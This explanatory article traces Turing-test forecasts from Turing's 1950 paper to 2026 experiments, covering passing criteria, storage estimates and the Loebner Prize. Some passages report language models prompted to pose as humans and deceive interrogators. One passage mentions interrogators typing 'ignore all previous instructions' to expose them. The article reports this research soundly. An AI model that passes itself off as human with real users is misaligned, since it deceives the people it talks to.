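# When machines would pass the Turing test: forecasts, conditions and results from 1950 to 2026

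## The test, its conditions and what counts as passing

In the Turing test, a person using only text tries to tell a machine from another person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 in the philosophy journal *Mind*. He called it the imitation game and offered it as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. Since then people have forecast when a machine would pass, bet on the date, run contests and argued that no machine ever could. Some machines have passed versions lasting five and fifteen minutes, and a well-known bet on a two-hour version runs until the end of 2029. Forecasters have often had different tests in mind, because Turing left much of the procedure open.

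### The game and its two modern forms

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game played by three people. A man and a woman sit in another room from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator sends them typed questions and at the end must say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, so if asked about the length of his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully, though the man can also claim to be the woman. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often.

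Read literally, this has a machine posing as a woman, and some commentators read it that way. In a 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland says Turing probably didn't mean this. Later in the paper a man takes the woman's place, and in a 1952 radio discussion Turing spoke of the machine pretending to be a man.

The version that most people now regard as standard, the three-party test, drops the question of sex. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) had each interrogator exchange messages with two hidden witnesses at once, on a split screen. The interrogator knew that one witness was a human and the other a machine, and had to decide which was the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human, so guessing would give it 50 per cent.

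A two-party test has one witness, and the interrogator says whether that witness is human or machine. This form also comes from Turing, who compared the game without its second player to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands something or has merely memorised it. In the 1952 broadcast he described a jury whose members each question a single hidden player. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, notes that Turing saw a risk that jurors would answer "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled by one. An earlier experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), used the two-party form because it is easier to run and because the result does not depend on how human a third player seems.

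The three-party test can be harder for a machine because the interrogator compares it with a real person rather than with a mental picture of how people type. The interrogator also has to pick one witness as the human, so someone who would call every witness human, and give any machine a perfect score in a two-party test, must reject one of the two. Jones and Bergen add that the two forms support different conclusions. Success in the two-party test means that people easily mistake the machine for a human, while a 50 per cent win rate in the three-party test means that they cannot tell it from one. The comparison can also help the machine, if the human witness is curt or eccentric.

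### What a forecaster has to fix

A prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by a certain year leaves most of the test unspecified, including its length. Turing's 1950 forecast mentions five minutes of questioning, but on Proudfoot's reading he set no duration for the test itself and left open whether it needed one, since interrogators could play until they felt sure. He also did not say how many games to play. In the five-minute studies by Jones and Bergen, the median game ran to eight messages, which leaves little room to follow up a suspicious answer. By contrast, *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), which sets out the rules of the 2029 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, gives every judge two hours with every candidate.

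Turing's forecast refers to "an average interrogator", and scholars disagree about what that means. Copeland takes it to exclude computer scientists, psychologists and anyone else with relevant training, which fits Turing's remark in 1952 that the jury "should not be expert about machines". Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, takes the average to be mainly statistical, computed over the verdicts of many interrogators so that their individual quirks cancel out. On Copeland's reading, an adversarial test, whose judges know how such machines work and try hard to expose them, is harder than the one Turing forecast. Many later forecasters have wanted the harder test, which is reasonable if they say so in advance.

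The human witnesses matter nearly as much, since the machine competes against them in a three-party test. Proudfoot observes that varying the human player's age or command of the language can make the machine's task easier or harder. Shared background also matters, because students questioning fellow students can ask about lunch spots on campus, while strangers on the internet have less common knowledge to ask about. For this reason, the rules of *A Wager on the Turing Test* require human witnesses whom the judges do not know, personally or by reputation. The language of the conversation is another condition, and *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) considered whether Finnish language and culture would make imitation harder.

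Asked in 1952 which questions were permitted, Turing answered "Anything". He added that they need not even be questions, according to Proudfoot's IEEE Spectrum article *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. But her encyclopedia entry says the test disallows the trick questions that computer scientists use to unmask chatbots, such as sentences with a deliberately ambiguous pronoun. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Which questions are allowed affects scores, because the most accurate interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiments were those who typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though few tried either.

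The machine is allowed to lie, and more or less has to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that a machine that refused to lie would give itself away when asked "Are you a machine?" Turing allowed it "all sorts of tricks". In an example in his paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the reply, after about 30 seconds, is 105621 instead of 105721. Turing may or may not have planted that error, but he wrote elsewhere in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". The 2029 bet lets both the computer and the human witnesses invent their life stories. A machine trained always to admit what it is would fail under any of these rules, however well it could converse.

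### Four passing criteria

People have used at least four rules to decide from the judges' verdicts whether a machine has passed the test.

One possible pass mark comes from Turing's forecast that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. In a three-party test, this means the machine wins at least 30 per cent of the time. Whether the forecast sets a pass mark is disputable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the test from the prediction and treats the percentage and the five minutes as details of the prediction only. The disagreement became public in 2014, when organisers of a contest declared that a chatbot had passed after fooling a third of the judges.

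**Interrogators are wrong as often as in the man-and-woman game.** Turing framed his new question this way, and Copeland argues that the man-and-woman game is therefore part of the scoring procedure. The rule requires two sets of games. If interrogators misidentify the players in 40 per cent of the man-and-woman games, the machine must mislead them in at least 40 per cent of its own games. The pass mark therefore depends on how well the men in the sample impersonate women. The rule's advantage over the others is that it compares the machine's pretence with a human's.

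**The machine passes if interrogators cannot beat guessing.** In a 1976 passage quoted by Kabbach, the philosopher James Moor asked whether the interrogator's probability of a correct identification is "significantly greater than 50 percent". In a three-party test, the machine therefore passes with a win rate of 50 per cent, or one close enough that luck could easily explain the difference. *Cultural Competence in Context* used a similar rule that also allows "undecided" verdicts. It subtracts wrong identifications from right ones and divides by the total, so a score near zero means the judges did no better than chance.

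A problem with this third rule is that a machine passes when no difference is found, so bored interrogators who click at random will pass any machine. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) argues more generally that people may fail to tell a machine from a human because of their own limits as observers, and that the usual test cannot distinguish this from a real likeness. Jones and Bergen guarded against random clicking by including ELIZA, a simple rule-following chatbot from the 1960s. Their interrogators reliably identified the human when ELIZA was the alternative, so they were at least paying attention. Jones and Bergen also checked whether any machine's win rate was significantly *above* 50 per cent, which random clicking would rarely produce.

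Under the rules of *A Wager on the Turing Test*, three judges each interview one computer and three humans, then decide whether each candidate is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three humans.

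### One result, two winners

Suppose a machine plays 100 five-minute, three-party games against ordinary people, and the interrogators pick it as the human in 36 of them. This example is hypothetical, but Jones and Bergen measured the same win rate, 36 per cent, for a real system given only minimal instructions.

The interrogators were right in 64 of 100 games, which is below 70 per cent, so the machine meets the first criterion. It fails the third, because if the interrogators had been guessing, the machine would have won 36 games or fewer in only about one in 300 such experiments. They could evidently tell the difference, but not very reliably. A forecaster who predicted a pass by that year using Turing's 70 per cent criterion and one who predicted no pass using the guessing criterion can therefore both accurately claim to have been right.

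The second criterion can't be applied until somebody runs the man-and-woman games. The machine would pass if the error rate in those games were 30 per cent, but fail if it were 45 per cent. The 100 games don't settle the fourth criterion either, because the judges in the bet give a separate verdict on each candidate instead of choosing between two. If each of three judges independently had a 36 per cent chance of taking the machine for a human, two or more would do so in about 30 per cent of trials, before the ranking is taken into account. A panel that small can therefore easily pass a machine that a large experiment would fail.

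The number of games matters for the other rules as well. If the machine had won 9 games out of 25, its win rate would still be 36 per cent, but guessing would produce a result that low about 11 per cent of the time. That is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, so the interrogators would not have shown that they could do better than guessing, and the machine would pass under Moor's wording. The machine's success on the first criterion is also less secure than it looks, because interrogators whose true accuracy was exactly 70 per cent would score 64 or lower in more than one experiment in ten.

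### Possible machines, existing machines and dates

Disputes about the test also mix three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether any possible computer could pass. This was Turing's main concern. He set aside the computers of 1950 and asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well". He argued that because a digital computer with enough memory and speed can imitate any other, the question is whether some program would enable such a computer to pass. The second is whether an existing machine can pass, and answering it requires running the test. The third is by what date a machine will pass, which is the subject of most forecasts and all of the bets.

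A sound argument that no computer could pass would settle all three. A failed contest shows only that the programs entered in it did not pass. A success shows that passing is possible under the conditions of that test, but not that a machine could pass a longer or more adversarial version. Turing could be badly wrong about the year and still right that a machine would eventually pass. The date of a first pass also depends on when somebody holds the test. A bet that a machine will pass a two-hour test cannot be won until someone runs one, even if a machine could already pass it.

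The machines tested now are mostly language models. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes a language model as a program trained on large amounts of text, which learns the statistical patterns of language in order to predict the next word. By repeating this prediction, it can continue a text and so hold a conversation. What it writes depends on the messages so far and on a prompt, a set of written instructions that comes before them. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, the minimal prompt gave some background information and told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. A persona prompt also told the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

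The persona prompt raised one system's win rate from 36 per cent to 73 per cent. Kabbach argued in 2025 that language models were unlikely to pass consistently, because their makers aim for correct and exceptional answers while ordinary people make mistakes, but allowed that different training could change this. The persona prompt achieved much of the same effect without retraining. Jones and Bergen count the prompted model as the machine that passed. To the objection that the prompt's writers deserve part of the credit, they reply that every program, including ELIZA, depends on human instructions. Requiring a model to work out a convincing persona for itself is a harder condition. With the minimal prompt, neither of the two leading models in Jones and Bergen's five-minute studies met it against the undergraduates, who identified the human significantly more often than chance.

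## Turing's forecasts of 1950 and 1952

In the 1950 paper, Turing asked himself, "Why not try the experiment straight away?" Several digital computers were already working, and he agreed that it would be easy to collect some interrogators and count how often they were right. But his question was about imaginable computers, not the ones already built. He called this "only the short answer". In the longer answer, which takes up two sections of the paper, he explained why a question about imaginable machines is less vague than it sounds.

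### From imaginable machines to storage and programs

Turing allowed only digital computers in the game. He described such a computer as having three parts: a store, which holds information as paper does for a person doing sums; an executive unit, which carries out single operations such as an addition; and a control, which makes sure that the operations follow the instructions. The store also holds the instructions, so a programmer can give the machine a new job by changing what is in the store, without changing the machinery.

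He then described a wider class, the discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that turns by a third of a revolution every second unless a lever stops it, and lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A small table gives the next position for each position of the wheel and the lever, so anyone who has the table can work out what the lamp will do. A digital computer can do this too, and with enough speed and storage it can print the same answers as another discrete-state machine. Turing imagined the two machines as the hidden players in an imitation game, and concluded that the interrogator could not tell them apart. He called digital computers universal because a single one can imitate any discrete-state machine, given a new program for each.

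This is why Turing could reduce the question about imaginable computers to one about a single computer with enough storage, more speed and a suitable program. Such a program can exist only if a calculation can reproduce human conversation, which universality doesn't show. Turing stated his assumptions more explicitly in a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*: that brains are a sort of machine, that calculation could in principle predict their behaviour, and that the computer has the storage and speed to do it. He mentioned that the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy makes such predictions impossible.

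Turing suggested a way round this in a letter of about June 1951 to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, reproduced in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024). If neurons behave partly at random, a computer can't predict what a brain will do next, but it can still calculate "random samples of its behaviour". That would be enough for the imitation game, because the machine has to give answers that some person might give, without matching any particular person's.

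### The 1950 forecast

In his 1950 paper, Turing said he believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He expected these computers to have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (bits). Elsewhere in the paper he gave the date as "the end of the century".

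Strictly, Turing predicted only that the programming would be possible. But he also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment. In January 2000 six programs competed at Dartmouth College in the United States, and Akman and Blackburn report that the judges were 91 per cent correct after five minutes. A defender of the forecast could reply that a better program was possible on the computers of 2000 and that nobody had written it, but Turing didn't leave himself that defence.

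Turing also predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Gonçalves takes this to be the real prediction, and the 30 per cent rate of mistakes to be a restatement of it in round numbers. On this reading the imitation game was a thought experiment. Turing varied the pair of hidden players during the paper (man and woman, machine and woman, two machines, machine and man) and never said how many interrogators he wanted. He also called some of his arguments "recitations tending to produce belief". His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, described the paper as propaganda and remembered Turing giggling as he read parts of it aloud. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) also defends the changing conditions, as illustrations of the range of things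 a universal machine can imitate.

Turing's forecast looks like a sincere guess supported by some rough calculations. He estimated the storage capacity of the brain and counted how much program he wrote in a day. He would have had little reason to do either if he had only wanted to offer an image of cultural change, though that aim would explain why he specified the test so loosely. He presented the forecast as a conjecture, and said that conjectures are important because "they suggest useful lines of research".

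### How much storage

Turing measured a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in. A wheel with three states has a capacity of about 1.6 bits. The computer then working at Manchester, where Turing was based, had about 2 to the power 165,000 states, and so a capacity of about 165,000 bits. This is very little, since by Turing's reckoning a hundred sheets of paper, each with fifty lines of thirty decimal digits, hold as much as three such machines.

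He also added up the machine's storage: 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 bits each, eight electronic tubes of 1,280 bits each and about 300 bits elsewhere, for a total of 174,380 bits. By either figure, the 10⁹ bits in his forecast were about 6,000 times the machine's capacity.

Turing based his figure of 10⁹ bits on estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He inclined to the lower values and believed that only a very small fraction served the higher types of thinking, while most of the rest probably held visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game required more than 10⁹, "at any rate against a blind man". He presumably added that condition because a blind witness has no remembered sights for the interrogator to ask about, so the machine would not need them either. He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2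 × 10⁹ bits, twice the space his machine would have for its program and all its knowledge of the world.

Turing's storage figure depends on a guess about what fraction of the brain matters for conversation. He took a tenth of the lowest estimate of the brain's capacity, whereas a tenth of the highest would have been 10¹⁴ binary digits.

Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, calls a capacity of 10⁹ "fanciful speculation" at the time Turing wrote. Turing thought it was more attainable, because he considered 10⁷ already practicable with existing techniques. Growing from 10⁷ to 10⁹ in fifty years would take one doubling every seven and a half years. Even starting from the Manchester machine's capacity, one doubling every four years would have been enough.

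Personal computers with about 10⁹ bits (128 megabytes) of main memory, the storage capacity Turing had forecast, became common around 2000, according to *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009). Turing's count for the Manchester machine included its slower magnetic store. If hard discs are counted in the same way, ordinary computers reached his figure some years earlier. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray called the technology forecast "astonishingly accurate, if a little pessimistic" and the forecast for machine intelligence optimistic.

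Having 10⁹ bits on time doesn't mean that 10⁹ bits are enough. LLaMa-3.1-405B, a language model that the company Meta released in 2024, is one of the systems that interrogators in the San Diego experiments could not reliably tell from a person. The number in its name refers to its 405 billion weights, the numerical values that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up:

405 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹² bits

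LLaMa's figure is about 6,500 times Turing's, which was larger than the Manchester machine's by about the same factor. LLaMa's figure is also well within the range Turing quoted for the whole brain.

LLaMa may have used far more storage than passing the test requires. Meta wasn't trying to build the smallest program that could play the imitation game, and the model's weights also let it write computer code and answer in several languages, which is little use when imitating one English speaker for five minutes. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would reduce the total to about 1.6 × 10¹² bits, though that might make the model worse. At 16 bits per weight, Turing's 10⁹ bits would hold about 62 million weights. We can't tell from LLaMa's success whether a model of that size, or a quite different program, could manage the same conversation.

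Turing was even less worried about speed. He thought computers probably did not need to be any faster, because the parts that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He regarded this as a "margin of safety" that could make up for speed the machine might lose in other ways.

### Sixty programmers or one child

What remained, Turing wrote, was "mainly one of programming". He produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, one person would need a million days, or more than 2,700 years, to write 10⁹ digits. He therefore imagined about sixty workers keeping at it for the whole fifty years:

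60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

If they rest on Sundays, the total falls to about 9.4 × 10⁸, which is still close enough. Turing added the condition that none of the work could be thrown away.

Turing took the fifty years from his forecast and calculated that the job, 3,000 years of one person's work, would need sixty workers. The calculation isn't evidence for the date, because 600 people could do the same work in five years and six people in five hundred. It does show that a large office could have written the program, though enormous, provided that its staff knew what to write.

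In 1951 Turing admitted that nobody knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain. *Can Digital Computers Think?* compared the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island. The writer can't get enough paper, which stands for storage, and wouldn't know what to write on it if they could.

Turing had already proposed a remedy in the 1950 paper, which was to write a program for a child's mind and then teach it. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, the program could be short, and teaching would supply the rest. He expected the teaching to take about as much work as bringing up a human child.

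Turing expected that nobody would find a good child program at the first attempt, so experimenters would have to teach one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this with evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it are mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. He hoped this process would be much quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who has found the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will help instead of waiting for one to occur by chance.

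Turing's teaching method started with rewards and punishments. The machine would become more likely to repeat whatever it had done just before a reward, and less likely to repeat what it had done just before a punishment. This method alone would be very slow, because the pupil can't receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. Turing gave the example of a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess. The teacher would therefore also need a language for giving the machine orders. Turing left open how much to build in at the start, and considered both the simplest possible program and a complete system of logical inference. The machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes, but the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, persuaded him that teaching can work if teacher and pupil can communicate in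 both directions.

Turing had tried a version of this and taught one machine "a few things", but he thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. In his introduction to Turing's paper, Copeland says this was probably an earlier experiment on a machine that existed only on paper. Turing gave no estimate of how many child programs the experimenters would have to try. His figures cover the storage and the labour of writing out a known program, but not the work of discovering the program, which he considered the main difficulty. This omission is the weakest part of the forecast.

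Language models resemble Turing's child machines in some ways. Gonçalves argues that they have a relatively simple structure, acquire their abilities by learning, and so pass the test in roughly the way Turing would have found convincing. But Turing modelled the child machine on a child's brain, which uses little energy and develops among people, while language models use huge amounts of computing power. In training, each word of text corrects the model's prediction, which supplies far more information than a teacher could with rewards and punishments alone.

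In his other paper Gonçalves sets a stricter condition, that nobody may specially prepare a machine for the test. He infers this from a 1951 lecture in which Turing said it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that they automatically built up a structure planned in advance. Gonçalves concludes that the world has never seen a practical Turing test. This goes too far, because in the 1950 paper Turing wrote about "preparing our machine for its part in the imitation game" by teaching it, and also about a machine programmed to make arithmetical mistakes on purpose.

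### The broadcasts of 1951 and 1952

Turing repeated the end-of-century date on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. He thought it probable that, at the end of the century, a machine could be programmed to answer questions in such a way that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether the answers came from a man or from the machine. He had in mind an oral examination with typed questions and answers. According to Allan Jones's *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (2004), the sound recording does not survive, but a transcript the BBC made from it does.

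Turing mentioned no five-minute limit and no percentage. If anything, he was predicting more than in 1950, because an interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time can't be finding the task extremely difficult. He added that this was only his opinion and that there was "plenty of room for others".

Turing also said in the talk that imitating anything as complicated as the human brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. This is far below the 6,000 of the previous year, but it refers to a different computer, because the university had replaced its prototype with a commercial machine, the Ferranti Mark 1, in February 1951. In the same series of talks, the engineer Freddie Williams, who had helped to devise its memory, said that a computer's designer had to find room for about half a million binary digits. A hundred times that is 5 ×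 10⁷, a twentieth of 10⁹. Since Turing said "at least", the two estimates are consistent, but the later one doesn't confirm the earlier one.

He was less sure in private. In the letter to Worsley, written within weeks of the broadcast, he called the difference between brains and machines "largely a quantitative matter". But he thought that imitating a brain probably required immensely more storage than anyone had, and "possibly more than we shall ever have". He added that even with enough storage, people might never find the right program.

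In January 1952 the BBC broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing proposed a test in which a jury would have to judge "quite a number of times", sometimes facing a real man, and the machine would pass only if it took in a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. He said he was not claiming at present either that machines could pass this test or that they couldn't.

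When Newman brought up a contest with "no questions barred", Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance. Counted from the 1952 broadcast, that means 2052 or later. Both quotations come from Proudfoot's article in IEEE Spectrum.

| Occasion | Date forecast | Conditions mentioned | What the machine would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper in *Mind*, 1950 | About 2000 | Average interrogator, five minutes | Interrogator right no more than 70 per cent of the time |
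| BBC talk, May 1951 | End of the century | Typed questions, no length given | "Extremely difficult to guess" which it is |
| BBC discussion, January 1952 | 2052 or later | "No questions barred", no length given | Some chance of success |

### A later date or a harder test?

Either Turing had become more pessimistic by 1952, or he was giving a date for something more difficult. Proudfoot favours the second explanation, or something close to it, since she dismisses as a myth the idea that he forecast a pass for about the year 2000.

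Turing's forecasts of 1950 and 1952 can plausibly be reconciled as predictions about different versions of the test. The 1950 forecast describes a limited success, in which the interrogator has five minutes and is still usually right. Five minutes of typing allows only a handful of questions, so the interrogator leaves most subjects untouched, whatever the rules allow. Without the time limit, the machine has to cope with anything a patient questioner can think of. Turing could easily have believed that the short version was fifty years away and the unlimited version at least a hundred.

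Turing gave different dates for different achievements. In the 1951 talk, he forecast a convincing question-answering machine by 2000. He also discussed the danger that machines might come to think better than people and supersede them, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote". If that happened at all, he said, it would almost certainly be "within the next millenium" [sic].

But Turing's 1950 test already allowed questions on "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and the only thing the interrogator could not demand was a practical demonstration. The "considerable proportion" of the jury in the 1952 version might be no larger than the 30 per cent implied by the first forecast. Turing also wanted jurors who were not experts on machines, which makes the machine's task easier. The main difference is then that the 1952 version had no time limit, and we can't tell from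 the surviving words whether Turing had this in mind when he answered Newman.

The 1951 talk is the larger problem for Proudfoot's reading. In it Turing set no time limit on the questioning, and he required that it be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a machine was answering. He still gave the end of the century as his date. Eight months later he said it would take at least a hundred years. Unless he meant "extremely difficult to guess" very loosely, or had an easy set of questions in mind, he had become less confident.

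There is some evidence, though thin, that Turing was growing cautious. In 1950 a BBC producer, Archibald Clow, reported that Turing didn't seem keen to talk along the lines of the *Mind* paper, and suspected that an unfavourable reaction to it had made him "excessively cautious". But Turing repeated the forecast on air the following May. The letter to Worsley is better evidence, because in it Turing himself doubted that the storage or the program would ever be available.

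In 1950 Turing saw no need for faster machines, but he may have changed his mind by 1952. In that year's discussion he said that time was "the one question which will involve all the real technical difficulty", as Copeland notes in his introduction to Turing's paper. Newman had just described a chess program that would take thousands of millions of years to examine every possible game, so Turing may only have meant that exhaustive search was hopeless. Or he may have begun to doubt his earlier margin of safety on speed.

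Turing probably meant to say a hundred years in 1952, since the speakers read from prepared scripts and Proudfoot found that he had made more changes to the original script than any of the others. But no calculation survives to support that figure, whereas the storage and labour estimates support his 1950 forecast. The 1952 figure therefore deserves less weight as a forecast, even though it came later.

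Turing probably gave a later date in 1952 both because he was forecasting a harder test and because he was less confident than he had been in May 1951. Since the tests differ, the 1952 date does not replace the 1950 one. If no machine met the five-minute standard until the 2020s, the 1950 forecast was more than twenty years too early. The 1952 forecast would be too late if a machine got through unrestricted questioning before 2052.

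## The Loebner Prize: a contest held before any program could pass

In 1991, nine years before the date in Turing's first forecast, a small research institute in Massachusetts, the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, began to hold the test as a yearly contest. Robert Epstein, a psychologist, organised it. His old friend Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer who had trained as a sociologist, funded it and pledged $100,000 for the first program to pass. In August 1991 the organisers told the *Guardian* they were "confident that within 10 to 20 years a system will pass", which put the first pass between 2001 and 2011. Shieber (1994) quotes this forecast in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* and calls it hubristic.

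### ELIZA and PARRY

Programs had been fooling people for 25 years by then. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in 1964 and 1965 and modelled it on a therapist who turns patients' remarks into questions. The program picked out key words, matched the remark to a stored pattern and filled in a set phrase. When a user typed "I am unhappy", it asked whether coming here would help them not to be unhappy. When nothing matched, it replied with something like "Please go on". Christian (2011) writes in *Mind vs. Machine* that many early users were convinced they were talking to a person, and that some still believed it after Weizenbaum himself had told them otherwise.

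Kenneth Colby's program PARRY simulated a paranoid patient. In 1972 Colby and colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients, and asked them to pick out the simulation. The psychiatrists did no better than chance, so PARRY passed by the guessing criterion, though they couldn't ask questions of their own. Paranoid patients often dodge questions or change the subject, as does a program that doesn't understand the question. Weizenbaum replied with a parody, a model of an autistic patient that never answered and needed only a typewriter with no computer attached.

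### A test made easier

The prize committee, which included Weizenbaum and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and W. V. Quine, planned the contest for almost two years. Epstein recalls in *The Quest for the Thinking Computer* that it sometimes debated small points for months. The committee dropped Turing's pairing of one machine with one human because it saw no way to match several programs with equally convincing people. Each judge would question every terminal, knowing only that at least two led to humans and at least two to computers. The judge would then rank the terminals from least to most human-like and draw a line between those judged to be machines and those judged to be people.

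The program with the best median rank won the yearly prize. To pass, it needed a median rank at least as high as that of just one human witness, so a single unconvincing witness could have lowered the pass mark for every program. The 2029 bet is stricter on this point because its computer has to match two of three humans.

The committee also thought that no existing program had any chance in an open conversation, so it "took great pains to protect the computers", Epstein writes. It added two restrictions. Each terminal had one posted topic, chosen by the programmer or agreed with the human witness, and the judges had to keep to it. The judges also had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited them through a newspaper advertisement that required little more than the ability to type, and screened out anyone with computer science expertise.

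Referees had to enforce these rules but struggled to say what they meant. One suggestion was to allow anything a person might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. If the topic was Washington, a judge could then ask whether the city had any zoos, but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket. A question about marmosets in Washington seemed odd, but one about marmosets in the Washington zoo seemed fine to all but one referee, who thought it strayed from the topic. Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee, concluded that the committee's limits on the subject had not really limited the task. A program that can discuss only Washington still has to handle questions about food, crime, architecture and animals.

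### Boston, 8 November 1991

Six programs competed at the Computer Museum in Boston in front of about 200 people. The committee had planned for four human witnesses, but the rented computers for two of them wouldn't connect, and after almost two hours the committee started the contest without those two witnesses. Shieber says each conversation was cut from about 15 minutes to about seven to meet the journalists' deadlines. Epstein remembers the judges changing terminals about every 13 minutes, a figure that may include the time between conversations.

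Both humans finished ahead of all six programs in the overall ranking, so no program passed by the committee's criterion. But five of the ten judges mistook the winning program, by the New York programmer Joseph Weintraub, for a person. Two made the same mistake about Colby's new program, which discussed romantic relationships, and one about a program posing as a seven-year-old. No judge mistook any of the other three programs for a person.

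Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a human witness whose topic was Shakespeare, for a machine. At least one of them reasoned that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Epstein adds that she quoted long passages word for word and that her replies appeared all at once, while Weintraub's program imitated a person typing, including slips and corrections.

The missing witnesses may have caused some of the errors. The judges knew that at least two terminals were human, and now exactly two were. Any judge who classed Clay as a machine therefore had to class a program as human or break the rules. Shieber thought this might explain one or two of the mistakes, and Epstein agreed that it could have forced two, which leaves most of them unexplained.

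Weintraub's program had fooled half its judges, more than the 30 per cent implied by Turing's forecast. He advertised it as the first to pass the Turing test, until Dennett threatened to sue him on the committee's behalf. But Turing's interrogator could ask about almost anything, and Weintraub had found a topic that hardly restricted his program's answers.

### Why nonsense won

Most of the programmers picked ordinary subjects, such as Burgundy wine or dry martinis, so their programs faced ordinary questions. When a judge asked the martini program what gin is made of, it replied that it was not sure. It then failed to answer four more questions, giving the same reply to the last two.

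Weintraub's topic, "whimsical conversation", was a manner of talking rather than a subject. When a judge asked for a joke to lift the clouds, his program produced a stock remark about the weather, repeated part of the judge's message with the pronouns changed, and groaned. Such a reply would have seemed like a failure from a wine expert, but it more or less suited whimsical conversation. A judge could take a fitting reply as wit and an irrelevant one as whimsy. One judge, a Harvard graduate student quoted by Christian, thought the program was human because it was "weird and funny, in a normal sort of way".

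Shieber called the trick "PARRY's finesse" and noticed that the ban on trickery protected it well. At the press conference, he asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, or asking the same question several times, but both were against the rules. Shieber thought Weintraub had exploited a loophole elegantly and deserved to win.

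Epstein largely accepts this explanation. He writes that the program may have won "for the wrong reasons", because people make allowances for a jester as they do for a small child. The audience was harder to fool, perhaps because its members could confer. Only five of the 77 people who returned forms labelled Weintraub's program human.

The committee favoured clearer subjects in 1992. Weintraub entered under "men vs. women" and won again, against only two other programs.

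### Shoes with springs

Shieber's main complaint was about the prize itself. He argued that a technology prize works if its purpose is clear and the task is just beyond what people can already do. His example of a good prize is the Kremer prize, which a British industrialist set up in 1959 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight. Nobody was seriously trying to build such an aircraft then, but scientists already understood the aerodynamics, the materials and the human body well enough that only the engineering remained, though it was very hard. The *Gossamer Condor* won the prize in 1977, when several other teams were also flying substantial distances.

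He then imagined a prize for human-powered flight founded in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's time, with a contest every year and an award every year. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the aerofoil in the twelve months before the next contest, so the sensible plan for everyone is to build bigger springs. After 25 years the head of the committee looks at the springs and announces that human-powered flight has made little progress. (Epstein had said after the Boston contest that little progress had been made in the 25 years since ELIZA.)

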